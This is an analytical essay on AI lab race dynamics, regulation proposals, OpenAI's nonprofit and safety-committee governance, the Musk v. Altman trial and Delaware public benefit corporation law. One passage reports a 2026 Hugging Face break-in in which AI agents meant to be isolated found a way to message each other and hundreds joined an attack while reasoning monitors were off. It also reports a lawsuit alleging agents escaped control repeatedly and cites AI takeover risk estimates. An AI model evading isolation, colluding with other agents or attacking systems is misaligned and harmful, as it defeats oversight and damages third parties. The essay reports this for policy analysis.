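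A modest subsidy to a careful firm can reduce overall safety. Suppose two firms each have a performance of 100 and so an even chance of winning. A subsidy raises the careful firm's performance to 150 and its chance to 60%. The other firm can restore even odds by moving computing power from safety to performance. The careful firm may use some of its subsidy for safety, but this may not make up for what its rival has cut.

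A very large subsidy works better because it can put one firm so far ahead that nobody can compete with it. That firm no longer has to hurry and can spend its cheap computing power on safety. This result assumes the prize is fixed. A company that could earn more by building a more powerful system might keep rushing even with no rivals.

It also matters why a firm is careful. When only the winner can cause a disaster, Jensen and colleagues find that it is better to subsidise a firm that thinks safety is hard to achieve than one that thinks it is easy, provided their beliefs are far enough apart. If the firms differ only in how bad they think a disaster would be, subsidising the less worried firm is often better, because it can then relax and the more worried firm won't sacrifice much safety to catch up. Similarly, in the two-firm race, a caring follower reduced the risk more than a caring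 leader that still tried to win.

Investors have given Anthropic and OpenAI comparable sums, so neither is close to having an unbeatable advantage. Buying Anthropic's shares because it seems somewhat safer than OpenAI could therefore make the race more dangerous. The case for buying is stronger for someone who thinks Anthropic is far safer.

### Do careful leaders pull rivals up?

These models mostly treat a firm's values as fixed, but Anthropic hopes to change how its rivals behave, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". Besides competing for recruits, Anthropic publishes safety techniques that other companies can copy and risk analyses that help the public judge the whole industry. Amodei thinks this works better when Anthropic is ahead, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the field.

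Fried and Reiter expect the opposite when only one or two companies have guardians, meaning people with the power to put the mission before investors. If such a company gives up a profitable opportunity for its mission, they argue, "unguarded" firms will rush to take it.

In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied stronger safeguards to more capable models. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Anthropic's example may have encouraged the other two, but governments were also asking for such policies. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, then required the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

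Outside inspection may be spreading in the same way. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators access similar to its employees'. A White House accord has since called for similar steps across the industry. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has also given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

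Fried and Reiter's claim fits the cases where a company turned down business. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI made a deal within a day. After Google left its Pentagon drone project, the data company Palantir took over much of the work. Anthropic also held back a working chatbot in the summer of 2022, partly to avoid speeding up the race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became the market leader.

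When one company holds back, the public can still benefit even if a rival steps in. OpenAI said its Pentagon agreement kept limits similar to Anthropic's, and Anthropic's delay in 2022 may have postponed the chatbot race by a few months. But competition can also weaken safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to loosen its own if a competitor released a dangerous system without similar protections.

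On this evidence, companies readily copy practices that are cheap, visible and attractive to recruits, such as publishing a safety policy. They are much less likely to copy a rival's refusal to sell something, because they can win the customers it turns away. Slowing down is more like refusing a sale, so competitors are less likely to copy it.

### The case for common rules

Competition can make restraint more expensive. Suppose that waiting three months to use a new model costs a company $1 billion in delayed sales and another $4 billion from customers who move to its rivals. If every company has to wait, rivals can't win those customers by moving sooner, and the cost falls to about $1 billion. A company that cares moderately about the public might accept that loss but not a $5 billion one.

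A common rule also helps in the race model. Suppose the law requires both firms to keep safety at 0.5 or higher. The follower can't go below that, so the leader can raise its own safety to 0.7 and still win with its lead of 0.2. The risk falls from 60% to 30% without any change in either firm's motives. Tsoy likewise finds that minimum safety standards never reduce investment in safety, though very strict ones could slow the use of AI or drive the supplier out of the market.

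The companies could try to agree on limits among themselves. Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make such cooperation easier: firms trust each other, gain a lot if they all cooperate, lose little if others cheat, gain little by cheating themselves, and lose a lot if everyone cheats. Frontier AI firms probably meet the last condition if the technology is as dangerous as their leaders believe. The other conditions are harder to meet, because a firm that secretly keeps training could gain months on its rivals.

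American competition law is another obstacle. Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that officials might treat an agreement to pause as a conspiracy among competitors to restrict output. Joint safety tests are easier to defend, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. A year earlier, Anthropic had asked the government to clarify which kinds of cooperation are legal. Felstead suggests clearer guidance and new legal protection for safety work, because even an unfounded fear of prosecution can stop companies from cooperating.

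This is partly why people in the industry have turned to governments. In an open letter published on July 28, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Amodei called for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and said some of this would need the government's help.

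In November Amodei proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a general slowdown at the frontier. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), the speed limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Amodei also suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases. OpenAI's leaders wanted laboratories to prove their safety measures before building more intelligent systems. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked on the same day for strict limits.

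### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, who advises President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets the government to make rules for the industry's own benefit. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raises the same suspicion, that the companies want to protect their position and keep out new competitors.

Rules can keep out smaller competitors. If audits cost every developer $50 million a year, Anthropic would pay less than 0.1% of its annual revenue, at the third quarter's rate, but a small start-up could go bankrupt. But a newcomer at the frontier already needs billions of dollars for computing power, so another $50 million would keep out few firms that could otherwise compete. The danger of regulatory capture is greater if the rules also cover smaller developers or people who adapt freely available models.

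Sacks proposes instead that the companies slow down by themselves if they want to. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks prefers product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products cause, to government approval. Europe has taken a similar approach, with strict liability rules that start on December 9, 2026.

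Liability makes carelessness more expensive for every company, so it reduces the advantage of cutting corners. But it works poorly for the worst disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Amodei worries that AI agents could soon do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage by taking over computers across the internet. That could be more than even Anthropic has. Telling companies to slow down voluntarily doesn't stop them from losing customers to those that refuse.

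David Karpf, another critic, worries that the rules would be too weak. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that nobody can rely on the AI industry to restrain itself, and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. Amodei compared independent evaluators at Anthropic to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish them. This is a good objection to voluntary evaluators, but also a reason to support a law that gives evaluators real power.

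### The bills before Congress

California's law is already in force, but Congress has passed nothing comparable. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. On December 4, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious proposals on frontier AI, none of them law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in how much they would change what a company loses by showing restraint.

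| Proposal | Who would test the models | Main requirement | Effect on a company that slows down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Outside evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards | It could check more easily how careful its rivals are, but they could still move faster |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval before a model's release | Its rivals would have to wait for approval too |
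| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Government safety standards, with possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Its rivals could face the same speed limit, and would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |

The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes audits, incident reports and duties that increased with the developer's size, under uniform national standards. Lori Trahan, a Democrat who supported that bill, has since revised it. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original, has not formally joined the new version.

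Neither the revised FRONTIER Act nor the other two proposals would override stronger state laws. This is some evidence against regulatory capture, since a company seeking a law for its own convenience would probably ask for one weak national standard to replace the many state ones.

The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would largely write into law what the Trump administration already does. A president can abandon an informal practice much more easily than a law. However, approval before release would do less to slow a company that uses its best models privately to build better ones. The SAFE AI Act would cover this by having evaluators test models before companies use them internally and by letting the regulator require people to oversee the research.

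The SAFE AI Act would do the most to help companies hold back despite competition, but it is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost immediately, while most of its other measures would start 18 months after it passed. If the computing power behind the best models keeps quadrupling each year, it will grow eightfold in those 18 months.

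A national law would also not apply to competitors abroad. In the two-firm race, suppose the minimum safety level of 0.5 applies only to the leader. The follower can then win with a safety level just under 0.3, and it prefers this to staying behind. The risk rises to about 70%, higher than with no rule. A much stricter rule for the leader would reduce the risk in this example, but not if two foreign firms were racing each other close behind.

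Amodei thinks that the right choices can make the risks very small, and he says little about agreements with other countries in his November essay. Lifland disagrees. He thinks that reducing the risks that much would take many years of slower progress, and that America's lead over China is far too short to allow this without an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a slowdown. The two countries have so far got no further than a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the White House announced in September 2026.

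## Nonprofit control and the case of OpenAI

Until governments agree on common rules, the public depends partly on the restraints that companies place on themselves. The oldest of these is the nonprofit form, which bars an organization from paying its surplus to the people who control it. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit still formally controls its business.

### Hansmann's theory of nonprofits

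*The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), by the legal scholar Henry Hansmann, gives the best-known explanation of why nonprofits exist. Suppose a woman gives $100 to feed a family she will never meet. She can't tell whether $90 of it bought food or only $10. A relief company with shareholders could keep whatever it didn't spend, so it would have a reason to spend as little as possible. The managers of a nonprofit have less reason to cheat her because they aren't allowed to keep the difference. Hansmann called the donor's problem "contract failure". He thought it also explained nonprofit nursing homes, whose patients may be too ill to judge their own care.

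The rule has drawbacks. A nonprofit can't sell shares, so it may struggle to grow, and because nobody owns the surplus, there is no strong incentive to cut waste. Managers can also get around the rule by paying themselves too much. The nonprofit form is therefore most useful where buyers or donors find it unusually hard to judge what they are getting.

OpenAI's first donors were in much the same position as the woman in the example. They paid for research that was supposed to benefit strangers for decades, and they could hardly check whether it did. Its customers today can't easily judge its safety work either, a problem Askell and colleagues noted for AI buyers in general.

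### A model of hidden quality

The economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer modeled this idea in *Not-for-Profit Entrepreneurs* (2001). The numbers here are illustrative. An owner promises a service of quality 10 and collects the price before she delivers it. Quality *q* costs her *q*²/2 dollars to provide, so each extra unit costs about *q* dollars. Buyers can't check the quality, but they can guess how far an owner in her position will cut it, and they pay $10 for each unit they expect. The owner has some conscience, so each unit she falls short of her promise bothers her as much as losing $4.

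If she runs an ordinary company, she keeps every dollar she saves. At a quality of 8, a small cut in quality saves her about $8 per unit and bothers her only as much as losing $4 would, so she makes it. She stops cutting when quality reaches 4, where the saving equals the $4 that the cut bothers her.

If she runs a nonprofit, she can enjoy the surplus only indirectly, perhaps through a nicer office. Suppose a dollar of surplus is then worth 50 cents to her. She stops cutting quality at *q* = 8, where half of *q* equals 4.

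| | Ordinary company | Nonprofit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality delivered | 4 | 8 |
| Price | $40 | $80 |
| Cost of providing it | $8 | $32 |
| Surplus | $32 | $48 |
| What the surplus is worth to the owner | $32 | $24 |
| Cost to her conscience | $24 | $8 |
| Owner's overall gain | $8 | $16 |

The owner would choose a nonprofit, even though it limits what she can take, because buyers pay more for a promise they can believe. If buyers could check quality themselves, she would deliver a quality of 10 under either form. She would then choose an ordinary company, because she would gain $50 from it and only $25 from a nonprofit.

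The result depends on the owner's conscience and on how well the ban on payouts works. An owner who didn't mind breaking promises would cut quality to zero under both forms, because the ban reduces the temptation to cheat but doesn't make anyone care about keeping promises. Even with her conscience unchanged, if the original owner found ways to enjoy 80 cents of each dollar instead of 50, quality would fall from 8 to 5. A nonprofit whose leaders profit through other businesses could therefore behave much like an ordinary company.

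### Evidence from health care

Nursing homes provide one of the better tests. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Atul Gupta, Sabrina Howell and colleagues, 2024) examines American homes that private equity firms had bought. These firms buy businesses, often with a lot of borrowed money, and usually aim to sell them at a profit within a few years.

Homes owned by private equity tended to admit healthier patients, so a simple comparison of death rates would mislead. The researchers instead used the fact that people usually choose a home nearby, which makes whether the closest one belongs to a private equity firm somewhat like random assignment. Among patients whose choice depended on distance, going to a private equity home raised the death rate by about 11%. These homes also had fewer nursing staff and complied less well with care standards.

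Most American nursing homes are already for-profit, so this study mainly compares stronger profit incentives with weaker ones. That makes it a good test of Glaeser and Shleifer's mechanism but a poorer guide to what happens when a nonprofit converts. Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha (2014) compared 237 hospitals that converted to for-profit ownership with 631 similar hospitals that didn't. The converted hospitals' finances improved more, and deaths among their older patients did not rise relative to the other hospitals. Investor ownership can evidently do serious harm, but it does not always do so.

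Neither result transfers easily to AI. Researchers could count deaths in thousands of nursing homes and hospitals, but nobody can compare the rates of AI catastrophe at nonprofit and for-profit laboratories. Poor nursing care harms the home's own patients, whose families may complain or move them, whereas many victims of an AI disaster would never have been customers. Unlike a nursing home that hires extra nurses, an AI laboratory that spends more on safety also risks losing a technological race.

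OpenAI also differs from a nonprofit hospital in its structure. Nobody may take a nonprofit hospital's surplus, including the managers who run it. At OpenAI, the ban on payouts covers only the Foundation, so the people who train and sell the models have the ordinary incentives of a for-profit company.

### How the nonprofit's role shrank

OpenAI was solely a nonprofit from 2015 to 2019, when it created a for-profit subsidiary with a limit on investors' returns. The nonprofit kept control of the subsidiary's management and the right to govern any AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could in principle have decided not to sell any AGI.

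In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end this arrangement. A new public benefit corporation would have run the business, and the nonprofit would have had its own staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have kept shares in the company but had no special power over it.

OpenAI needed to satisfy Delaware's attorney general because its nonprofit is incorporated there, and California's because the nonprofit operates and holds assets there. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began her review in October 2024 and hired a financial adviser to examine the terms, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also investigated. In May 2025, after talks with both officials, OpenAI (2025) wrote to Bonta's office that the nonprofit would stay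 in control after all.

The conversion took effect on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company's shares. The coalition Not For Private Gain had urged the attorneys general to block the restructuring. In its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), it compared the result with the earlier structure and the abandoned original proposal, and judged it much better than that proposal.

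| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nonprofit's power over the business | Full control of management | None beyond its votes as a minority shareholder | Appoints the directors and must approve safety decisions |
| When the mission outranks profit | Always | Never | On safety and security only |
| Who governs AGI | The nonprofit | The company | The company, subject to the nonprofit's safety powers |
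| Attorneys general's oversight | Broad, through the nonprofit | Almost none | Narrower, but with specific written promises |

Without the officials' intervention, OpenAI would probably have become a public benefit corporation with a wealthy charity as one of its shareholders. But the Foundation lost its authority over most of the business. It can no longer decide on prices, advertising or how fast to expand, except by replacing the directors who make those decisions.

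### What the attorneys general required

The Foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors through its special Class N shares. Under the agreement between OpenAI and the California Department of Justice (2025), the company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell most of its assets or create new shares that vote on directors.

Shareholders other than the Foundation can also remove directors. Not For Private Gain found that this takes a two-thirds vote and that shareholders can dismiss no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. At the time of the conversion, these other shareholders held 74% of the shares. If votes follow shares, the holders of about nine-tenths of that stake would have to agree to remove a director against the Foundation's wishes, and the Foundation would then choose the replacement. Investors could therefore remove a director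 they thought too cautious, but they couldn't easily take over the board.

A greater weakness is that the agreement lets the Foundation's directors give up the Class N shares. They must give California at least 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or a material reduction in the shares' rights. The attorney general has no explicit veto, although he could go to court.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the whole enterprise develops and releases AI. It can demand safeguards or stop a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The company also promised the committee an "effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot serve as a director of the company but can attend its board meetings. The public can't tell exactly how far these powers extend because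 OpenAI has not published the contract and 2024 board resolution that contain the details.

The company's directors must also consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security. If a new model would bring in $2 billion but had an unresolved security flaw, the directors of a normal public benefit corporation could weigh the revenue against the danger, whereas OpenAI's would have to ignore the revenue. Most companies would not accept such a strong rule, and Not For Private Gain (2026) considers it the most important of the 20 concessions.

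The rule leaves two gaps. First, somebody has to decide whether a question is about safety. Lobbying against a safety law could count as safety or ordinary business, and OpenAI has not explained where it draws the line. Second, a director could support the risky release because she believes that AGI will benefit humanity only if OpenAI builds it first. She would be obeying the rule by considering only the mission, but she would make the same decision as the shareholders.

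### The committee's first test

When OpenAI completed the conversion, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory". He saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter gave some evidence against this at the Musk trial in May 2026. He testified that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, that its requests for more information had delayed others, and that nobody at OpenAI had resisted. Kolter did not explain publicly what worried the committee or how long the delays lasted, so they may have been significant or trivial. Still, they suggest that the committee had some influence.

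The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a harder test. Not For Private Gain reconstructs the events from published investigations. About 1,200 AI agents that should have been isolated from each other found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 joined the attack. OpenAI's staff had noticed agents communicating in May. On June 27 they connected suspicious activity with the security test, but advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI was not running its tools for monitoring the models' reasoning on these tests. It didn't realise that its agents were responsible until after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

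The models involved were still in training or testing, so the committee's power to block a release would not have stopped them. But its authority also covers development, so it could have demanded better isolation and monitoring if it knew about the earlier signs. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the committee knew. Afterwards, OpenAI assigned the committee to oversee the investigation.

A committee of part-time directors can't follow hundreds of experiments without help. The company must give the Foundation whatever staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation decides what is reasonable if they disagree. Yet by September 2026 Not For Private Gain could find no public sign that anyone at the Foundation worked full-time on overseeing the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and described the Foundation as a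 "grantmaking organization", although an agreement gives the Foundation the final decision on safety.

### Two boards with the same people

The *OpenAI Report Card* is a campaign document that grades OpenAI and argues throughout that the company has failed, so each of its charges needs checking separately.

Its main charge about the board is accurate. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors are also directors of the company, so the Foundation's power to dismiss the company's directors is held mostly by those directors themselves. Kolter and the other director who is not on the company's board would need the votes of at least four of the nine for a majority.

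OpenAI says that sharing directors between the Foundation and the company avoids "fragmented governance" and lets the mission and commercial success advance together. Shared directors do learn what the company is doing, and the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023 complained, among other things, of a lack of information. But shared directors also have two sets of duties, which are bound to conflict sometimes. OpenAI could keep Foundation directors informed without this conflict by letting them observe the company's meetings without voting, as Kolter already does.

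The Report Card also criticizes OpenAI for doing the bare minimum by adding a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI appointed that director, Paul Christiano, on September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. Delaware required two such directors, including Kolter, so Christiano's appointment meets its condition. California required "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter to serve only on the nonprofit's board, which could mean that an existing director should have left the company's board. That would have reduced the overlap between the boards a little more, but an independent newcomer may be worth more than an old colleague who gives up a seat on the company's board.

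Before joining OpenAI's board, Christiano led the company's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop the technique of training AI with human feedback. He also advises the US government on AI safety, and the OpenAI Foundation announced that in that role he would recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from evaluating models. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and he put that risk at about 4% over the next year.

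By November he put the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%. Constantin reported that he wanted AI laboratories to stop some of their work on algorithms "right now" (*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, 2026). Few directors speak so bluntly about their own industry. His public independence makes it harder for the Foundation to quietly ignore a danger, but he can't stop the work by himself.

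Kolter may not have a majority even on the safety committee. When OpenAI made the committee an independent body in September 2024, its other members were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, who now sit on the boards of both the nonprofit and the company. If all three still serve on the committee, they outnumber Kolter and Christiano by three to two.

### Directors' outside interests

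According to the Report Card, the Musk trial revealed a "pattern of self-dealing". Its chief example is the Cerebras contract, because Altman, Greg Brockman and D'Angelo all had personal stakes in the chipmaker. It adds that Altman has a stake worth about $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, a fusion company that has discussed selling power to OpenAI, and that Taylor runs Sierra, a business partner of OpenAI.

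Shortly before Christiano joined the Foundation board, Not For Private Gain checked all ten directors and found that six had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. D'Angelo runs Quora, a large OpenAI customer. Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for data centres. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined in July 2026, lead banks that use OpenAI's products.

These ties are a weakness, but the word "self-dealing" goes further than the Report Card's evidence. A company may lawfully do business with one of its directors if the other directors know about the interest and approve a fair deal. The Report Card doesn't establish that the Cerebras price was unfair or that anyone with a stake influenced the decision. A congressional committee is investigating Altman's business dealings, and ten state attorneys general have asked the federal securities regulator to examine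 them, but neither step establishes wrongdoing.

OpenAI considers directors with some of these ties independent, and the agreement with California lets the company's own board decide who qualifies. If independence means only not working for OpenAI, the board easily meets the requirement for an independent majority, since Altman is the only director who works for the company.

The directors' interests also differ. The head of a bank that buys AI services may want them to be reliable but gains little if OpenAI's share price doubles. A director who owns part of an OpenAI supplier gains directly when OpenAI builds faster. In Glaeser and Shleifer's terms, this second director has found a way to enjoy the surplus that a nonprofit's leaders are not supposed to take.

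The Foundation has a financial interest of its own. Besides its 26% stake, it will receive more shares if the share price rises tenfold within 15 years, and Not For Private Gain warns that this gives it a reason to prefer speed to caution. The money would go to charity rather than to the directors, but a director might sincerely believe that a delay would cost the world billions of dollars in grants.

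### What the agreement does not require

The Report Card overstates some of OpenAI's obligations. It claims that the agreement requires OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profits, but the agreement requires this of the company's directors only on safety and security. It also claims that the Foundation must properly staff its safety committee, but the agreement requires the company to provide resources that the Foundation reasonably requests. If the committee has too few staff, the Foundation may have failed in its oversight by not asking for more, but that would not clearly breach the clause.

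OpenAI's removal of "safely" from its tax return, reported by Fortune (2026), also changed less than the Report Card implies. Willison (2026) notes in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement* that the wording has some legal weight, because the tax authorities can use it to judge whether a charity is keeping to its purpose. But a charity's founding certificate has more legal weight, and OpenAI promised California that the mission in that certificate would not change. Delaware still describes the mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of AGI. The change in the tax return may reveal something about OpenAI's priorities, but it did not release the Foundation from its duties.

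### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, tried to enforce its original purpose in court. In a federal case filed in August 2024, he accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust, a legal duty to use donated money for the charitable purpose it was given for. He also accused them of unjustly enriching themselves and Microsoft of helping with the breach. Musk asked the court to undo the for-profit structure and direct $150 billion to a charitable trust.

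Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos. OpenAI replied that Musk had wanted control of the company himself and had stopped giving money when his co-founders refused. It said he sued only after OpenAI had succeeded and he had started a competitor, xAI.

After three weeks of evidence, the jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains the dispute over timing. Musk had three years to sue for breach of trust. Because he sued in August 2024, he needed to show that the breach happened, or that he could first have known about it, after August 2021. He argued that the breach was complete only in 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion and, in his view, the limits on profits disappeared.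 OpenAI answered that his donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had created the for-profit subsidiary in 2019.

The nine jurors' verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, May 18, 2026, and dismissed the claims. The first question on the verdict form was whether the claims had been filed in time, and the jurors' answer meant they had no reason to decide whether Musk's donations had created a trust or whether anyone had breached it.

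OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, insisted that the verdict was "a substantive one", because Musk had saved up his claims to use against a competitor. Time limits serve a purpose here, because investors put billions of dollars into OpenAI after 2019, and a donor who could wait to see whether the venture became valuable before suing would have a strange advantage. But the verdict doesn't vindicate the restructuring. If OpenAI did misuse charitable assets, the public lost as much as if Musk had sued in 2020.

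Musk announced that he would appeal, calling the verdict a "calendar technicality" (The Decoder, 2026). His appeal looks unlikely to succeed because appeal courts seldom overturn a jury's findings of fact. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes the judge as saying that a "substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding. Even if Musk won the appeal, the most likely result would be another trial rather than a ruling that OpenAI had broken its promises.

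### Who else can enforce a charity's purpose

OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, but very few people can sue to enforce it. American law generally reserves that right for the state attorney general, a charity's own directors and a few people with a special interest, because charities might otherwise spend their money fighting anyone who disliked their decisions. As directors, Christiano or Kolter could probably sue if their colleagues betrayed the mission, although directors rarely do so. The federal tax authorities can penalise a charity that enriches its insiders or withdraw its tax exemption, but these would be clumsy ways to make an AI model safer.

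The job therefore falls mainly to the attorneys general. In Delaware, Jennings formally represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means everyone. The reversal of May 2025 showed that she and Bonta have leverage. Under the agreement with California, senior people from OpenAI must meet Bonta's office every quarter, and either side can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent.

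But state officials answer to voters who also want jobs. The agreement with California opens with praise for the thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year that OpenAI brings to the state. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists a promise to stay in California among the concessions, alongside the protection of charitable assets and safety. Humanity as a whole has no particular interest in where OpenAI is based. An official worried about losing a large employer may settle for less on the points that matter to everyone else.

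Bonta nevertheless sued both the Foundation and the company on behalf of California on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face incident and similar ones. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, misled the public about its precautions and lost control of its agents more than 80 times. It quotes a sentence from Christiano's statement on joining the board as evidence of the danger. It also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give investigators detailed information. If this is true, an arrangement that relies on regular reports to the attorney general has started badly.

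OpenAI says it should not be singled out. A spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that every major laboratory faced the same problem (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). He added that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports and worked constructively with Bonta's office. No court has yet ruled on the dispute.

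The complaint leads with a law against unfair business practices and another that lets the state act against a public nuisance, meaning a danger or serious annoyance to the community. Neither law concerns charities, so California could bring the same kind of claim against Anthropic, Google or any other company. To win under charity law, the state would have to examine what the Foundation's directors knew and whether they betrayed their duties, whereas a nuisance claim is mostly about the danger itself. The lawsuit may force OpenAI to be more careful, but little of that would be due to the nonprofit's special promises.

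Those promises could matter more when OpenAI sells shares to the public, which its chief financial officer told employees would happen in 2027 or sooner. New investors may want the Foundation to have less power. If its directors agreed to this, California would have at least 21 days after receiving full details to decide whether to object, and could hire experts at the Foundation's expense. Delaware's review of the 2025 conversion took more than a year.

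## The public benefit corporation

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), a form that Delaware introduced in 2013, so their directors follow the same law on most matters other than safety and security. *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*, a note by the law firm Weil, counts nearly two dozen PBCs that are publicly traded or plan to be soon. Anthropic's November listing was set to make it the most valuable of them, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026).

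### What Delaware's statute requires

A public benefit corporation must name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation, the founding document it files with the state. Under Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, this can be any positive effect, or any reduction of a negative effect, on people, communities or interests other than the shareholders. Artistic, religious, medical and technological effects all qualify. The directors must balance that benefit with the shareholders' financial interests and the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct.

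The statute sets no weights for these three interests, so a board that cared a little about outsiders and one that cared a great deal could both claim to be balancing them. The company's stated public benefit may not narrow the board's choices much either. Anthropic's is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, and a director who thinks humanity is safer with Anthropic in the lead could count the company's own growth towards it.

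A director meets the duty to balance these interests if the decision was informed, free of conflicts of interest and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Judges do not redo the balancing themselves. Owning shares in the company does not by itself count as a conflict, so a director with $100 million of stock could vote to release a lucrative but risky model and still qualify as disinterested. The company's certificate of incorporation can also spare directors from paying damages for failing to balance these interests properly, as long as they had no conflict.

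At least every two years, the company must send its shareholders a statement on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must include the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company met the objectives. Because the board sets both the objectives and the standards, a laboratory could aim to publish 20 safety papers, publish 25, and report success in a year when its safeguards failed. The company doesn't have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless its certificate of incorporation requires it to.

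Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and those suing must together own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, they can instead qualify with $2 million of shares when that is less than 2%. At Anthropic's listing value of $1.5 trillion, 2% would be $30 billion, so the $2 million threshold applies. OpenAI is not listed, so its shareholders need the full 2%, or about $17 billion of stock at the March valuation. Few investors apart from the Foundation and Microsoft own that much alone. By contrast, Open Casebook notes that Delaware sets no minimum holding for shareholders who sue on behalf of an ordinary company.

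The public has no claim under the statute. Directors owe no duty to a person merely because she would gain from the stated benefit or is harmed by the company's conduct. Someone injured by an AI product can still sue the company under ordinary law, as she could if it were not a PBC.

It has also become easier for a company to stop being a public benefit corporation (PBC). Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) included a section on special votes for certain mergers and changes to the certificate, which has since been removed. A PBC can now drop its status with the same director and shareholder approval as most other changes to its certificate, unless its own documents require more. OpenAI's documents also require the Foundation's consent to a change of mission.

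### Twitter's board and Elon Musk's bid

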